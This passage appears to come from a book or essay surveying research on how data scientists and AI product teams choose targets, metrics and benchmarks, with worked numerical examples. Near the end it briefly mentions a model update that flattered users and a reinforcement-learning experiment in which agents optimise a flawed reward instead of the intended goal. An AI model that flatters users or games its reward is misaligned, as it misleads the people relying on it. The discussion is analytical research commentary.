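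P10 then found that the cardiovascular outcome was hard to predict from the available data, which included biomarkers (measurements such as blood test results) closely related to kidney function. P10 switched the target to a kidney outcome, which was easier to predict from the biomarkers.

At this point P10 traded validity for predictability. The model's input biomarkers were closely related to the definition of the outcome. Suppose a patient counts as having kidney disease once a blood marker falls below 60, and the model's input shows the marker at 62 today. The model can predict the outcome fairly well because 62 is close to 60. The prediction is accurate, but a doctor could have seen the same risk in the blood test.

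The swap also changed what a low score meant. A patient with healthy kidneys but a high risk of a heart attack would now get a low score from a model that is supposed to predict complications of diabetes. Better accuracy on the kidney outcome doesn't correct this, and a report that gave only the accuracy would make the second model look better than the first.

P10 knew about the problem with the biomarkers but accepted it because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, not to guide treatment. P10 would have given the problem more weight if the method were for use in a clinic. Accepting it was reasonable for this project, but a later team could take the second target from the literature, as P10 had taken the first. If that team were building a tool for doctors, it would be using a target that P10 had considered good enough only for a demonstration.

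### Whether improvising is sound

Guerdan and colleagues call this way of working "bricolage", a term from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. A bricoleur makes things from whatever is at hand, whereas an engineer draws up a plan and then obtains the parts. Traditional measurement theory resembles the engineer's method because researchers define a construct, design a test for it and then collect the data. Guerdan and colleagues argue that data scientists can rarely work this way, because they usually have to use data that somebody else collected for another purpose. Requiring them to follow the traditional order without giving them more resources would be unlikely to improve the results.

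A measurement plan can also overlook the drawbacks of collecting better data. The data scientist at the tutoring company opposed extra tests, even where possible, because they would take time from a crowded school calendar. Some problems also appear only when people work with the data. The essay-scoring team adopted a respected metric and discovered its defect by looking at the marks the model gave. Guerdan and colleagues therefore object to proposals that data scientists register a fixed target before training any model. They point to software development, where rigid advance planning gave way to methods that let a team revise its work as it goes.

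Defining the construct first can help keep a team's standards from slipping. If a team decides what "academic risk" means only after learning which outcomes are easy to predict, it has no fixed definition against which to judge a change of target. Guerdan and colleagues found in their interviews that participants in several projects had lowered their standards for validity to gain accuracy or simplicity, a pattern the researchers call "standard erosion". Each change can look sensible compared with the previous version even when the final target is far from the goal.

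The participants' successes are also weaker evidence for improvising than they may seem. The data scientist at the tutoring company was judging their own project when they called it "a really big success". They also said that, given a "magical oracle" that supplied any data they wanted, the team would have just collected test scores. Guerdan and colleagues take this as a sign that scarcity encouraged a creative solution. It also suggests that the participant considered that solution second best.

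Another participant worked on a model meant to find patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease. It predicted test results accurately, but doctors had ordered the tests for people who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The model's accuracy among tested patients did not reveal this problem, which the participant noticed by thinking about who was in the data. They found no way around it and stopped the project. They later learned of a statistical method designed for such data, which their training in machine learning had not covered.

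The two positions are partly compatible. Writing down what a construct means takes little effort and no data, but a team may have to try several proxies to find the best one available. Guerdan and colleagues propose that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start, then improvise within those limits. P10 could have written in advance that the target had to reflect heart disease as well as kidney disease, and the swap would have visibly failed that standard. The proposal lacks an agreed score for validity, so a team could set a vague minimum and later interpret it generously. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that researchers develop scoring guides for validity.

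*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* suggests a simple test that doesn't require such a guide, which is to check whether a proposed target predicts other outcomes related to the goal. P10 could have checked whether patients with the kidney outcome were also more likely to have heart attacks or long hospital stays. The test works equally well for planned and improvised targets, but it requires data on those other outcomes.

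### A project observed from the inside

Passi and Barocas studied a large American e-commerce and media company where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017, conducting more than 50 interviews and writing more than 400 pages of field notes. They call the company DataVector and describe a project at one of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp.

CarCorp collected details of people with poor or short credit histories who needed a loan to buy a car. It sold these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The goal then changed in several steps:

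1. The business team disagreed about what made a lead good, but everyone accepted that it should bring the dealer business. They settled on leads that a dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the teams decided to match each lead with the dealer most likely to finance it. The target would be dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared these with CarCorp.
3. The teams turned to credit scores, which strongly influence whether a dealer approves a loan. CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525. It hoped to predict the rest.
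4. Different suppliers used overlapping ranges, which were hard to reconcile. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so a good lead became one with a score above 500.

The last definition did not solve the problem with the ranges, because too many people fell between 476 and 525 and could be on either side of the line. The data scientist's models were at best slightly better than a coin toss at separating them. Free data from the American tax authority did not help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau but could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. The project stopped two months later.

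Passi and Barocas describe the result as a chain of proxies. The teams had replaced lead quality with the chance of getting finance, then with dealers' decisions, then with credit scores. Even when each substitution is good, accuracy falls as they accumulate. If each of the three were right for 90% of leads and the errors were independent, all three would be right for only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

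The final target would also have changed which borrowers could reach a dealer. The matching plan gave nearly every lead some chance, but under the credit-score plan CarCorp might never have passed on someone with a score of 490, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, since a model trained on past decisions could repeat the dealers' biases. They observe that the staff did not explicitly debate these ethical consequences. Available data, cost and the type of task influenced the choice much more.

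An interviewer who arrived after the project would probably have missed much of this. When a business analyst explained the failure in November, he described the last version of the problem, which was how hard it was to distinguish among people with low credit scores. He did not mention the difficulty of defining a good lead. The data scientist blamed the data. Both explanations are reasonable, but a listener would not learn from either that the teams had earlier pursued a different target. The researchers could compare these explanations with the earlier discussions because one of them was there in June. Guerdan and colleagues had no such record of their participants' projects, so they would have found it hard to detect an interviewee who had come to think of the last target as the goal.

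Observation also has limits. Passi and Barocas report one project in detail, which they chose because the work of defining the problem was especially visible, though they saw similar patterns in other projects at the company. The observer was also a colleague, whose presence may have affected what people discussed. CarCorp never used the model, so the case can show how a target comes to differ from a goal but not how that would affect borrowers.

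### When managers and builders mean different things

At CarCorp, the business and data science teams agreed on each new definition. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, covers projects in which such teams may not have agreed on the problem at all. RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience of building AI or machine-learning models, and identified five root causes of failure. According to Asia Financial's *Study Suggests Ways to Overcome High Failure Rate in AI Projects*, the most common was that people misunderstood or miscommunicated what the project was for.

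ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* repeats an example from the report. Managers ask for a model that will tell them what price to charge. The builders deliver one that finds the price at which the company sells the most, but the managers wanted the price that earns the most. Some invented numbers show how the two can differ. Profit is the price minus the unit cost, multiplied by the number sold:

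| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit if each unit costs 8 | Profit if each unit costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 14 | 60 | 840 | 360 | 720 |

When each unit costs 8, a model tuned to sales sets a price of 10 and gives up 160 in profit. Tuning it to revenue leads to the same mistake, even though revenue sounds closer to what the managers want. The forecasts may be perfectly accurate, as on the invented video site, so testing them would not reveal the problem.

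When each unit costs 2, the price of 10 is the right choice. With these sales figures, the two prices are equally profitable at a unit cost of 4, and the higher price is more profitable above that. A builder who had successfully used sales as the metric for a product that is cheap to make could use it again for an expensive one and choose the wrong price. The essay-scoring team made a similar mistake with its borrowed metric. The builder needs to know the unit cost, which may be in the accounts department's records rather than the sales data. The managers may not think to mention it because to them "the best price" obviously means the most profitable one.

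RAND recommends that leaders make sure technical staff understand a project's purpose and setting, and that they commit each team to a problem for at least a year. At CarCorp, the data scientists had asked the business team to collect dealers' decisions, but dealers had little reason to share them. A longer project might have helped, but it would not in itself have given dealers a reason to share.

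RAND's interviews cannot show how often misunderstandings ruin projects. The report's widely quoted figure, that more than 80% of AI projects fail, comes from outside estimates, not the 65 interviews. The interviewees also built models themselves, and managers might have blamed them for the failures they described. An engineer who optimised sales without asking about costs could sincerely remember that management never explained the goal. Without the managers' account or the original request, a researcher can't tell whether management explained the goal badly or the engineer failed to ask about it.

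*Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Mailach and Siegmund, 2023) draws on 73 recorded talks and interviews published by the MLOps community, an online group for people who put machine-learning models into use. It gives more of the managers' side, since about 59% of the speakers were managers or held other leading positions. Mailach and Siegmund found 17 "anti-patterns", meaning common practices that cause trouble.

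Several of the speakers' complaints concern metrics. Few people understand both the business and the technology, so a company's problem may be poorly explained to the data scientists, who then optimise the wrong metric. Some data scientists spend many iterations improving a single figure, such as accuracy, that has no clear connection to what the business needs. Mailach and Siegmund also describe a lack of production metrics, which measure whether a model is useful to the product and its customers. Without one, a team can't judge whether a successful prototype is worth releasing. In the pricing example, the forecast error for sales would be a development metric and the profit from actual sales would be a production metric. A team that measured only forecast error would have no reason to question the price of 10.

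The speakers said that managers often know too little about machine learning to judge what it can do. Some also described data scientists with little interest in business value, and one reported getting hate mail from data scientists for bringing up return on investment. Together with RAND's interviews, these accounts make it more credible that goals get lost between managers and builders, because people in both positions describe it. They don't show who is more often responsible.

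Mailach and Siegmund found a theme they call "hype-driven product creation" in 34 of the 73 recordings. The theme includes wrong and missing metrics, projects with no data, and the belief that every product needs machine learning. They deliberately did not count these complaints separately, so the number of speakers who mentioned metrics is unknown. Nearly 30% of the companies were consultancies or sellers of machine-learning platforms, which profit when other firms believe they have such problems. The recordings date from April 2020 to May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

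## How builders of language systems choose their metrics

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists who could change what their models learned to predict. Builders who work with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, usually can't, because another company has already trained the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that were running or piloting AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. Fourteen of the teams used a model exactly as its developer supplied it.

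These teams still need metrics to choose between models, word a prompt (the instructions that the model receives with each request) and decide whether a new version is ready for release. Their metrics do not affect the training objective, which the developer set earlier for a model that many other customers also use.

### Before chat models

In the last years before ChatGPT, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on software that writes or rewrites text, and surveyed 61 (*Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, 2022). Forty-five of the survey respondents were professors, other researchers or graduate students, so the results mostly describe research rather than product development.

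The interviewers asked separately which qualities a system should have and how participants measured them. Some participants answered the first question by naming a metric. One said that the text generator had to be good and that the team had matched the best published perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that people have written. If the text has N words and the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then:

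perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that gave every word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were always guessing among 20 equally likely words. Low perplexity is a sign of a good grasp of language. But the calculation doesn't use any text the model writes, so a model with an excellent score can still produce dull or false text.

The participant who cited perplexity clearly knew which metric the team used, and would have counted towards the 92% in the Mozilla survey who said they understood theirs. Asking them whether the metric matched the goal would have told us little, because they had described the goal in terms of the metric. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many participants described their goals this way.

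In the survey, 57% of participants said they always or often used metrics that others had developed for a different text-generation task. A common one is BLEU, which scores a machine translation by the words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "The meeting is moved to Tuesday". A system that writes "The meeting is moved to Thursday" shares five of its six words with the reference, while "We will now meet on Tuesday" shares only one. Counting shared words therefore favours the first sentence, even though it gives the wrong day.

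Half of the participants considered automatic metrics a reliable way to assess such systems, and 43% thought that a metric developed for one task could reliably be used for another. Of the 31 academics, 21 regularly reused metrics from other tasks but only 10 thought this reliable, so at least 11 reused metrics without thinking the practice reliable. Among the other 30 participants, 14 reused metrics and 16 thought it reliable.

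Academics may use metrics they doubt because other researchers expect them. Of all participants, 77% said they evaluated their systems partly to report results in a paper, and 55% ranked existing standards and practices among the three strongest influences on how they evaluated. In addition, 54% thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. Using many metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses, since five metrics that all reward shared wording could all score an output with the wrong day above a correct one.

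Another 26% of participants (16 people) had no plans to deploy their system. Since nobody was going to use it, there is no clear answer to whether their metric matched the stated goal. One interviewee said they usually tried not to think about users. This is defensible for a prototype, but Zhou and colleagues warn that research never meant for deployment is sometimes built into products by other people, who may adopt its metrics too.

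### Product teams at Microsoft

In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied product teams at Microsoft that were adding language models to the company's software. They interviewed 26 people, mostly engineers, managers and data scientists, then ran a survey to find out how common the interviewees' problems were. Four of the survey's statements concern the choice of metric.

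| Statement | Share who agreed | People, if 157 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Teams tend to select metrics ad hoc | 46.5% | 73 |
| Many teams rely on common metrics without considering whether they fit the use case | 31.2% | 49 |
| Suitable measurements are difficult to define | 46.5% | 73 |
| Offline and online metrics are far apart | 49.7% | 78 |

The survey had 332 responses, but only 182 of them covered the part on language models. Nahar and colleagues do not report how many people answered each statement. All 182 can't have answered all four, because one percentage in the table falls between 46.2% (84 of 182) and 46.7% (85 of 182). If the same number of people answered each statement, 157 is the only total up to 182 that produces every percentage in the table. With 157 randomly sampled respondents, the margin of error would be seven or eight percentage points either way.

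The respondents were not a random sample, however. Nahar and colleagues had no list of staff who worked on language models, so they emailed 12,878 people who had contributed to code repositories containing language-model code. Fewer than 3% responded, but many recipients probably ignored the email because they didn't work on language models. If only 1,300 of them did, the 182 responses would represent 14% of the intended group, which still leaves most of it out. We also can't tell how this skews the results, because people frustrated with their metrics had more reason to answer, but those with the worst problems may have been too busy.

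It is a coincidence that the 31.2% is close to the share of builders who doubted their metric in the Mozilla survey (32%). Mozilla's respondents judged their own systems, whereas Microsoft's respondents who agreed that "many teams" adopt metrics without checking them may have been describing their colleagues. The Microsoft figures are best read as evidence that a substantial number of people at a well-resourced company consider careless choice of metrics a common problem.

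The interviews show why the gap between offline and online metrics is hard to close. Before release, a team can have people read and score the model's answers. After release, privacy rules usually prevent developers from reading users' conversations, so teams rely on indirect signs. Almost all tracked whether users saw a feature, tried it and kept what it produced. Some counted how often the model apologised. Another measure, "aggregated session happiness", counts a session as successful if, for instance, someone uses a feature ten times without a failure. A user may keep a paragraph because it is good, or because they are short of time and plan to rewrite it later. One team therefore planned to compare the model's text with the version the user finally used, which would distinguish the two cases without anyone at Microsoft reading either text.

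Of the survey respondents, 57% had tried defining custom metrics through repeated discussion and advice from experts such as linguists, and nearly all who tried this found it useful. One engineer had built a metric that scored responses on ten dimensions and combined them into a final score. Such a metric can fit a product's purpose much more closely than BLEU, but the team has to decide how much each dimension counts. An interviewee described the work as "a social science problem more than a science problem".

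About half of respondents had also used a second language model to judge the first one's output. Most of them found this useful, although 65.6% of respondents agreed that such evaluations were unreliable and often needed several attempts. The judging model may also favour text that it would have been likely to write, whatever criteria the team gave it. Some teams used a model to judge things they could have checked exactly, such as whether generated code followed the rules of its language. Nahar and colleagues did not test how well any of these practices work, so the evidence for them is that people who adopted them were satisfied.

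### Whether benchmarks decide a release

A team that doesn't want to invent a metric can look up a model's benchmark scores, which developers publish widely. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy.

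All of these builders used benchmarks to compare models, but in product work a low score had more influence than a high one. One scientist described working late after scores fell shortly before a release and the team had to find a better version. The same scientist became "very nervous" when colleagues cited a benchmark score as evidence that a product was ready to launch. A software developer had never seen a launch decision depend on a benchmark.

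A benchmark can be useful for detecting faults even when it would be a poor target to optimise. If a customer-service model suddenly gets basic arithmetic wrong, something has probably broken, and the team should find the cause before customers notice. But the team learns almost nothing from correct arithmetic about whether the model can calm an angry customer.

Participants in product and policy work often found public benchmarks of limited use. A chief technology officer said none existed for the kinds of data his customers cared about, and his company assessed its models by hand because the differences that mattered were too subtle for a program to detect. A researcher on medical uses had found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to how a model would perform in a clinic. By contrast, people who worked on speech recognition were satisfied with their benchmarks. Their usual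 metric, word error rate, counts the mistakes a system makes in transcribing words, and accurate transcription is the purpose of a speech recogniser.

### Five difficulties in recent practice

The most detailed account of how product teams choose metrics comes from van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, who interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. Participants worked on products such as legal search, medical documentation, voice assistants for cars and a tool for fiction writers. They mostly used other companies' models, and many lacked the support that Microsoft's teams had. (The paper misquotes the Microsoft survey in two places. It was 76.6% of respondents who reported manual effort, not 76.6% of teams' effort that went on manual testing, and 36.3% agreed that many teams lack proper evaluation, not that they have it.)

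Van der Maden and colleagues group participants' problems into five challenges.

| Challenge | Participants who described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on what the evaluation is for | 10 of 19 | Colleagues in one meeting were all discussing different things |
| Defining what counts as good | 13 of 19 | A filter for offensive words fails in a music catalogue with an artist called Child Abuse |
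| Choosing a method | 13 of 19 | A participant found many academic frameworks, none tested on a real product |
| Technical and staffing limits | 10 of 19 | A model works only "two times in five" |
| Turning results into improvements | 17 of 19 | A team has a score of 0.5 and no plan for what to do about it |

The first challenge, that people involved with the same system have different concerns, complicates Mozilla's question. A participant in legal document analysis said that the employer cared most about invented answers, the software vendor and the users each wanted something else, and the technical staff were checking the system's settings. Another participant, at a company that makes case-management software, called a meeting to settle what everyone meant by evaluation. The designers and product managers had been talking about the user's experience, and the engineers about something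 quite different.

That second company settled on "groundedness", which is whether the customer's own documents support the system's answer. The product managers understood it better than the alternatives, and it met the least resistance. Groundedness is worth checking, but a grounded answer can still be useless. If someone asks whether they can return a coat after 40 days, and the system replies that returns are free and cites the correct document, it has not answered the question. A grounded answer may also be wrong if the document is out of date.

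Mozilla's researchers assumed that there was one stated goal when they asked builders whether the metric matched it. At this company, a product manager and an engineer could have had different goals in mind for the same system, so they could have given opposite answers and both been right.

The second challenge is that agreeing on a word doesn't settle what counts as good. Word error rate suited the speech-recognition builders in Hardy's study, but one of van der Maden's participants worked on software that writes up spoken clinical conversations, where a single wrong word can invalidate a whole report. A 200-word report that drops the "no" from "no fracture" has a word error rate of 0.5%, which is almost perfect by a measure that works well for subtitles.

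Some participants chose a metric because it was easy to explain. One who worked on content moderation reported the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The participant wanted "one number that can be understood", even by people who did not know what F1 meant. But a system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, and so does a system with the two figures reversed. The first misses a lot of abuse, while the second removes many innocent posts. A forum for children and a forum for political debate would need different systems, but the people choosing between them could not see the difference from F1 alone.

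The third challenge was choosing an evaluation method, and participants found little guidance they trusted. One looked through academic frameworks and found none that had been tested on a product. Others judged the output by feel, and some teams launched without evaluating at all.

Even a well-chosen metric can be hard to use, because a language model can respond differently to the same request and a single test is weak evidence. Suppose a system succeeds in 10 of 25 attempts, and in 13 of 25 after the team rewrites the prompt. The margin of error around the first result, 40%, is about 19 percentage points, so the 12-point improvement could easily be chance. More attempts would help, but each one adds to the cost if experts have to judge every answer.

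### Results that nobody can use

The fifth challenge, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap, affected the most participants. Their teams had collected results but didn't know what to change.

One of the two explanations builders give is that feedback may describe an overall impression but not its cause. One team tested its training chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted her criticism, but the cause could have been the prompt's tone, the character they had given the chatbot, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

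The other explanation is that the parts of a system interact. A chatbot that answers questions from documents has a component that searches for relevant passages, another that ranks them, a prompt and the language model itself, all with adjustable settings. A low score may come from a combination of these. To find the cause, van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. This is good practice, but it can miss exactly the kind of interaction they describe, as some invented scores show:

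| | Old search component | New search component |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 50 | 47 |
| New prompt | 46 | 68 |

A team that tests each change alone will see the score fall both times, return to the original, and never learn that the two changes together would have raised it by 18 points. Testing every combination avoids this, but six components with two options each already make 64 versions, and the team must run each one many times because the answers vary.

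Some of the 17 participants' examples concern organisations' unwillingness to act more than the difficulty of tracing causes. The participant whose company measured groundedness asked the developers what they would do if the score was 0.5, and the best answer was that they would watch for trends. Nobody replied when the participant asked whether the company would withdraw the product. Another participant described colleagues who heard about a problem late in development and released the product anyway. Better diagnostic tools would not help much in either company, but a team could decide before measuring which scores would delay a release, much as Guerdan and colleagues recommend for target variables.

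One data scientist chose measurements that "I can actively do something to improve". This is practical, but it can lead a team away from its goal. For example, a team that knows how to shorten replies but not how to make them less patronising may be drawn to average length as a metric, even if nobody complained about length.

### Judging by feel

Faced with these problems, 12 of the 19 participants began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the system informally and judging whether the answers seemed right. Some were quite systematic. The builder of the fiction-writing tool ran the same prompt for different characters, read the dialogue aloud and recorded scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Another participant wrote down what they liked and disliked in the output, then turned the notes into explicit criteria.

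Van der Maden and colleagues argue that heavy reliance on manual judgement may be a necessary response to the technology, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated it as a burden or a stage to get past. A request for a story or a piece of advice has many acceptable answers, and reasonable people disagree about which is best, so an automatic metric may have no correct answer to compare against. People reading the output can also notice problems that no one had thought to measure. A participant in Hardy's study said that what he called "vibes-based evaluation" still works when a new type of model makes the existing benchmarks obsolete.

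*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, notes that users try different tasks and judge the answers from their own point of view. Two people may then disagree about a model without either being able to show the other why. The builders of the patronising chatbot, for example, passed it after a vibe check, and only a person unlike them noticed the fault. A team that relies on vibe checks alone would also struggle to say whether this month's version is better than last month's, which they may remember only vaguely.

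Formal human ratings reduce these problems but do not remove them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company where three trainers scored 2,611 recordings of interviews conducted by an AI agent between March and August 2026. If a strict trainer gives an interview 6 out of 10 and a lenient one gives it 8, the average will rise from 7 to 8 when the team switches from splitting the scoring equally to using only the lenient trainer, even if the agent hasn't changed. The company could separate changes in the agent from differences between trainers because one trainer scored throughout the period and another scored recordings from nine of the same batches. Most vibe checks leave no record that would allow this correction.

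Vibe checks remained in use from 2022 to 2025, but this is only weak evidence that they are necessary. In Zhou's survey, 77% of participants regularly read their systems' output themselves, but only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. People might keep reading output informally because nothing better is possible, or because it is quick and they have a deadline. Van der Maden's interviews can't show which reason applies. The researchers specialise largely in design and human-computer interaction, fields that supply methods for this kind of judgement, and they acknowledge that their backgrounds shaped their interpretation.

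The defence of vibe checks is convincing for finding out what to measure, since a team has to look at some answers before it can say what is wrong with them. It is much less convincing for deciding that a product is ready, because people besides its builders should have a say in that. At least one participant's team divided the work this way, using vibe checks to decide what to look for and then asking users to rate a larger set of answers generated with different models and settings.

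### How teams evaluate agents

The choice of metric matters more for agents because they carry out tasks as well as produce text. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues supplemented their 20 interviews with a survey that drew 306 responses, 86 of them about agents in use or on trial. They state in their paper's summary that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. However, only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose several. The 74% represents the 23 who said that humans checked the output (95% interval 57% to 86%), and does not show that this was their main method. Sixteen used a language model as a judge, and 12 used both methods.

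In one common arrangement described in the interviews, a model acting as judge rates its confidence in each answer, experts review the doubtful ones, and the team checks a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, the team would never catch the judge's confident mistakes. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of two versions with live users. Evaluation was easier for teams building coding agents, because they could run the code to see whether it worked.

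Most other tasks give no such quick answer. One team, whose agent prepared requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, learned of mistakes only later, through lost money or delays for patients. The time a task takes is much easier to measure, and teams commonly used it to compare their agents with other ways of doing the work. In the survey, 80% of respondents with deployed agents gave higher productivity as a reason for building them, and only 12% gave lower risk. Pan and colleagues suggest that ease of measurement may explain part of this difference.

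If they are right, goals and metrics influence each other. CarCorp began with a goal and settled for whatever it could measure, while some agent builders may choose a goal because they can measure it. Their metric will then match the stated goal very well, but the product may still not be useful. For example, an agent that prepares an insurance request in three minutes instead of 30 meets a goal of saving time, even if insurers reject more of its requests and patients wait longer as a result.

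These teams were probably better at evaluation than most, since Pan and colleagues recruited heavily through their own networks and concentrated on agents that had reached real users. Younger companies may be less well equipped. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a December 2025 to January 2026 survey of 27 AI companies linked to one startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and nine relied entirely on a small set of model examples that they checked by hand. Only three had structured test data with automated scoring. Seventeen companies had little confidence in their evaluations and seven had a lot, so at least four of the confident ones lacked structured, automated tests. The survey accompanied a new method for evaluating agents, so the researchers had an interest in finding a need for one, but the low numbers are consistent with the interviews.

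Even a company with excellent tests may be measuring the wrong thing. Mohammadi, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, found that research on agent evaluation often overlooks business needs such as reliability guarantees and limits on who may see which data. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every benchmark and its intended users may still abandon it. Usage figures would show the decline but not the reason for it. The agent might be inaccurate, or it might be accurate but slower than doing the job oneself.

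Across these studies, builders' tools have changed more than their difficulties. Zhou's participants had perplexity and BLEU, while later teams had model judges, custom scores and far more data from live users. In every study, people still read the output themselves, and many doubted that their metrics measured what they cared about. Product builders seem less attached to published metrics than researchers were in 2022, but this may only reflect who took part, since the researchers needed metrics that a journal would recognise.

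### When a model has no single purpose

A video recommender has a stated purpose, however vague, but a general-purpose language model may be used to draft contracts or teach fractions, and its developer can't foresee most of its uses. Van der Maden and colleagues see this as a structural mismatch, since developers optimise for broad ability while the companies that deploy a model need it to be reliable at one task.

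One response is to test the model on many tasks and average the results. Suppose two models have these invented scores:

| Task | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising contracts | 90 | 70 |
| Teaching maths | 60 | 80 |
| Answering customers | 75 | 81 |
| Average | 75 | 77 |

Model Q has the higher average score, but a law firm should choose Model P. If the developer gave contracts 60% of the weight and the other tasks 20% each, P would score 81 and Q 74.2. Both averages are valid, but each describes how good a model is for a particular mixture of uses, which may not match any deployer's. Hardy and colleagues compare the problem to hiring, where an employer filling a specific job learns more from a candidate's experience of similar work than from a measure of general intelligence.

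A developer could avoid choosing tasks by asking users which answers they prefer. This metric applies to every use, and people who ask for help are often good judges of whether they received it. But they are poor judges of a legal summary that leaves out a clause they have never read. They may also prefer flattery to correction, a risk that became widely known through OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A deployer may also want something different from what users prefer. For example, a school may want a maths tutor that makes pupils work out the answer, while many pupils would prefer to be told.

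A third possibility is to measure how well the model follows whatever purpose the deployer gives it. The school could instruct the tutor to withhold answers, and the developer could test whether models follow such instructions. This seems the closest a general-purpose model's metric can come to matching its goal, because the goal is then to serve other people's goals. But the deployer has to state the purpose well, which more than half of van der Maden's participants found difficult even among colleagues. Another weakness is that a model that follows instructions perfectly will serve even a deployer whose purpose is to mislead its customers.

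Who should choose the metric depends on the stage. The deployer is better placed to choose the metric for a product, since it knows what the product is for and can ask its users. A law firm can find out which omissions from a summary would matter to its clients, while a developer with millions of users cannot do this for each of them. But a deployer can only select among models and adjust its own system around them. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that further training took too much effort and that they would have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the model. One team kept an older model running because the newer one, which the developer considered an improvement, disrupted its agent.

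The developer therefore can't leave the whole decision to its customers. It has to train the model on some objective, and any objective gives some uses more weight than others, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. The developer also has reason to set limits that no deployer can remove, because a deployed system may harm people who are neither its users nor its customers. Within those limits, the deployer should decide what counts as good for its own purpose and test for it. If it doesn't, as with the seven startups without explicit criteria, the developer's priorities apply by default, even though the developer may never have heard of the product.

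## Experiments in which specialists write the objective

Most of the product teams interviewed so far use a model as its developer supplies it, so they never write a training objective. Specialists in reinforcement learning write one as a reward function, which gives an agent points for what it does. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. Researchers can survey specialists about what they think of their reward functions. If the researchers give the specialists a goal, they can also check whether the reward function expresses it.

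### How a reward can favour the wrong behaviour

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ran such a check in Hungry Thirsty, a simulation where an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, can't eat while thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The specialist sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

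One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The table applies that participant's numbers to two behaviours. The step counts are invented, but they are roughly what one would expect with food and water in opposite corners.

| State | Reward per step | Steps if the agent stays at the water | Steps if it goes back and forth to the food |
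|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 20 | 75 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 180 | 80 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 | 0 | 5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total reward** | | **34** | **−12.75** |
| **Steps without hunger (the goal)** | | **0** | **45** |

The agent that stays at the water never eats, yet it earns more. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best strategy under this reward is to keep drinking indefinitely. Each of the four numbers looks sensible as a rating of how good a state is, which is what the participant meant it to be, but the agent adds up its rewards over the whole run, including 0.3 points for every step it spends at the water. 83% of participants rated states in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

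### What 30 specialists wrote

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, and the rest were mostly master's students and advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or passed an in-depth course. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and talked through their decisions as they worked.

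The specialists could have copied the goal by awarding one point for each step without hunger and nothing otherwise. Any available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 29 of the 30 specialists added something to it. Specialists often do this because in harder tasks an agent may succeed too rarely to learn from success alone. Extra points for intermediate steps, known as reward shaping, speed up learning but can change which behaviour earns the most. The experiment also encouraged shaping, since the ten best agents won their designers $10 and agents that learned quickly had an advantage.

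Booth and colleagues judged each reward by the best strategy under it, rather than by how well one agent learned from it. They calculated that strategy using value iteration and counted the steps an agent following it would spend without hunger. The reward encoded the task only if this count matched the best achievable one for every placement of food and water. Of the 30 participants' rewards, 25 passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had failed to encode the task. If the participants were a random sample, the 95% interval for this failure rate would be 36% to 70%.

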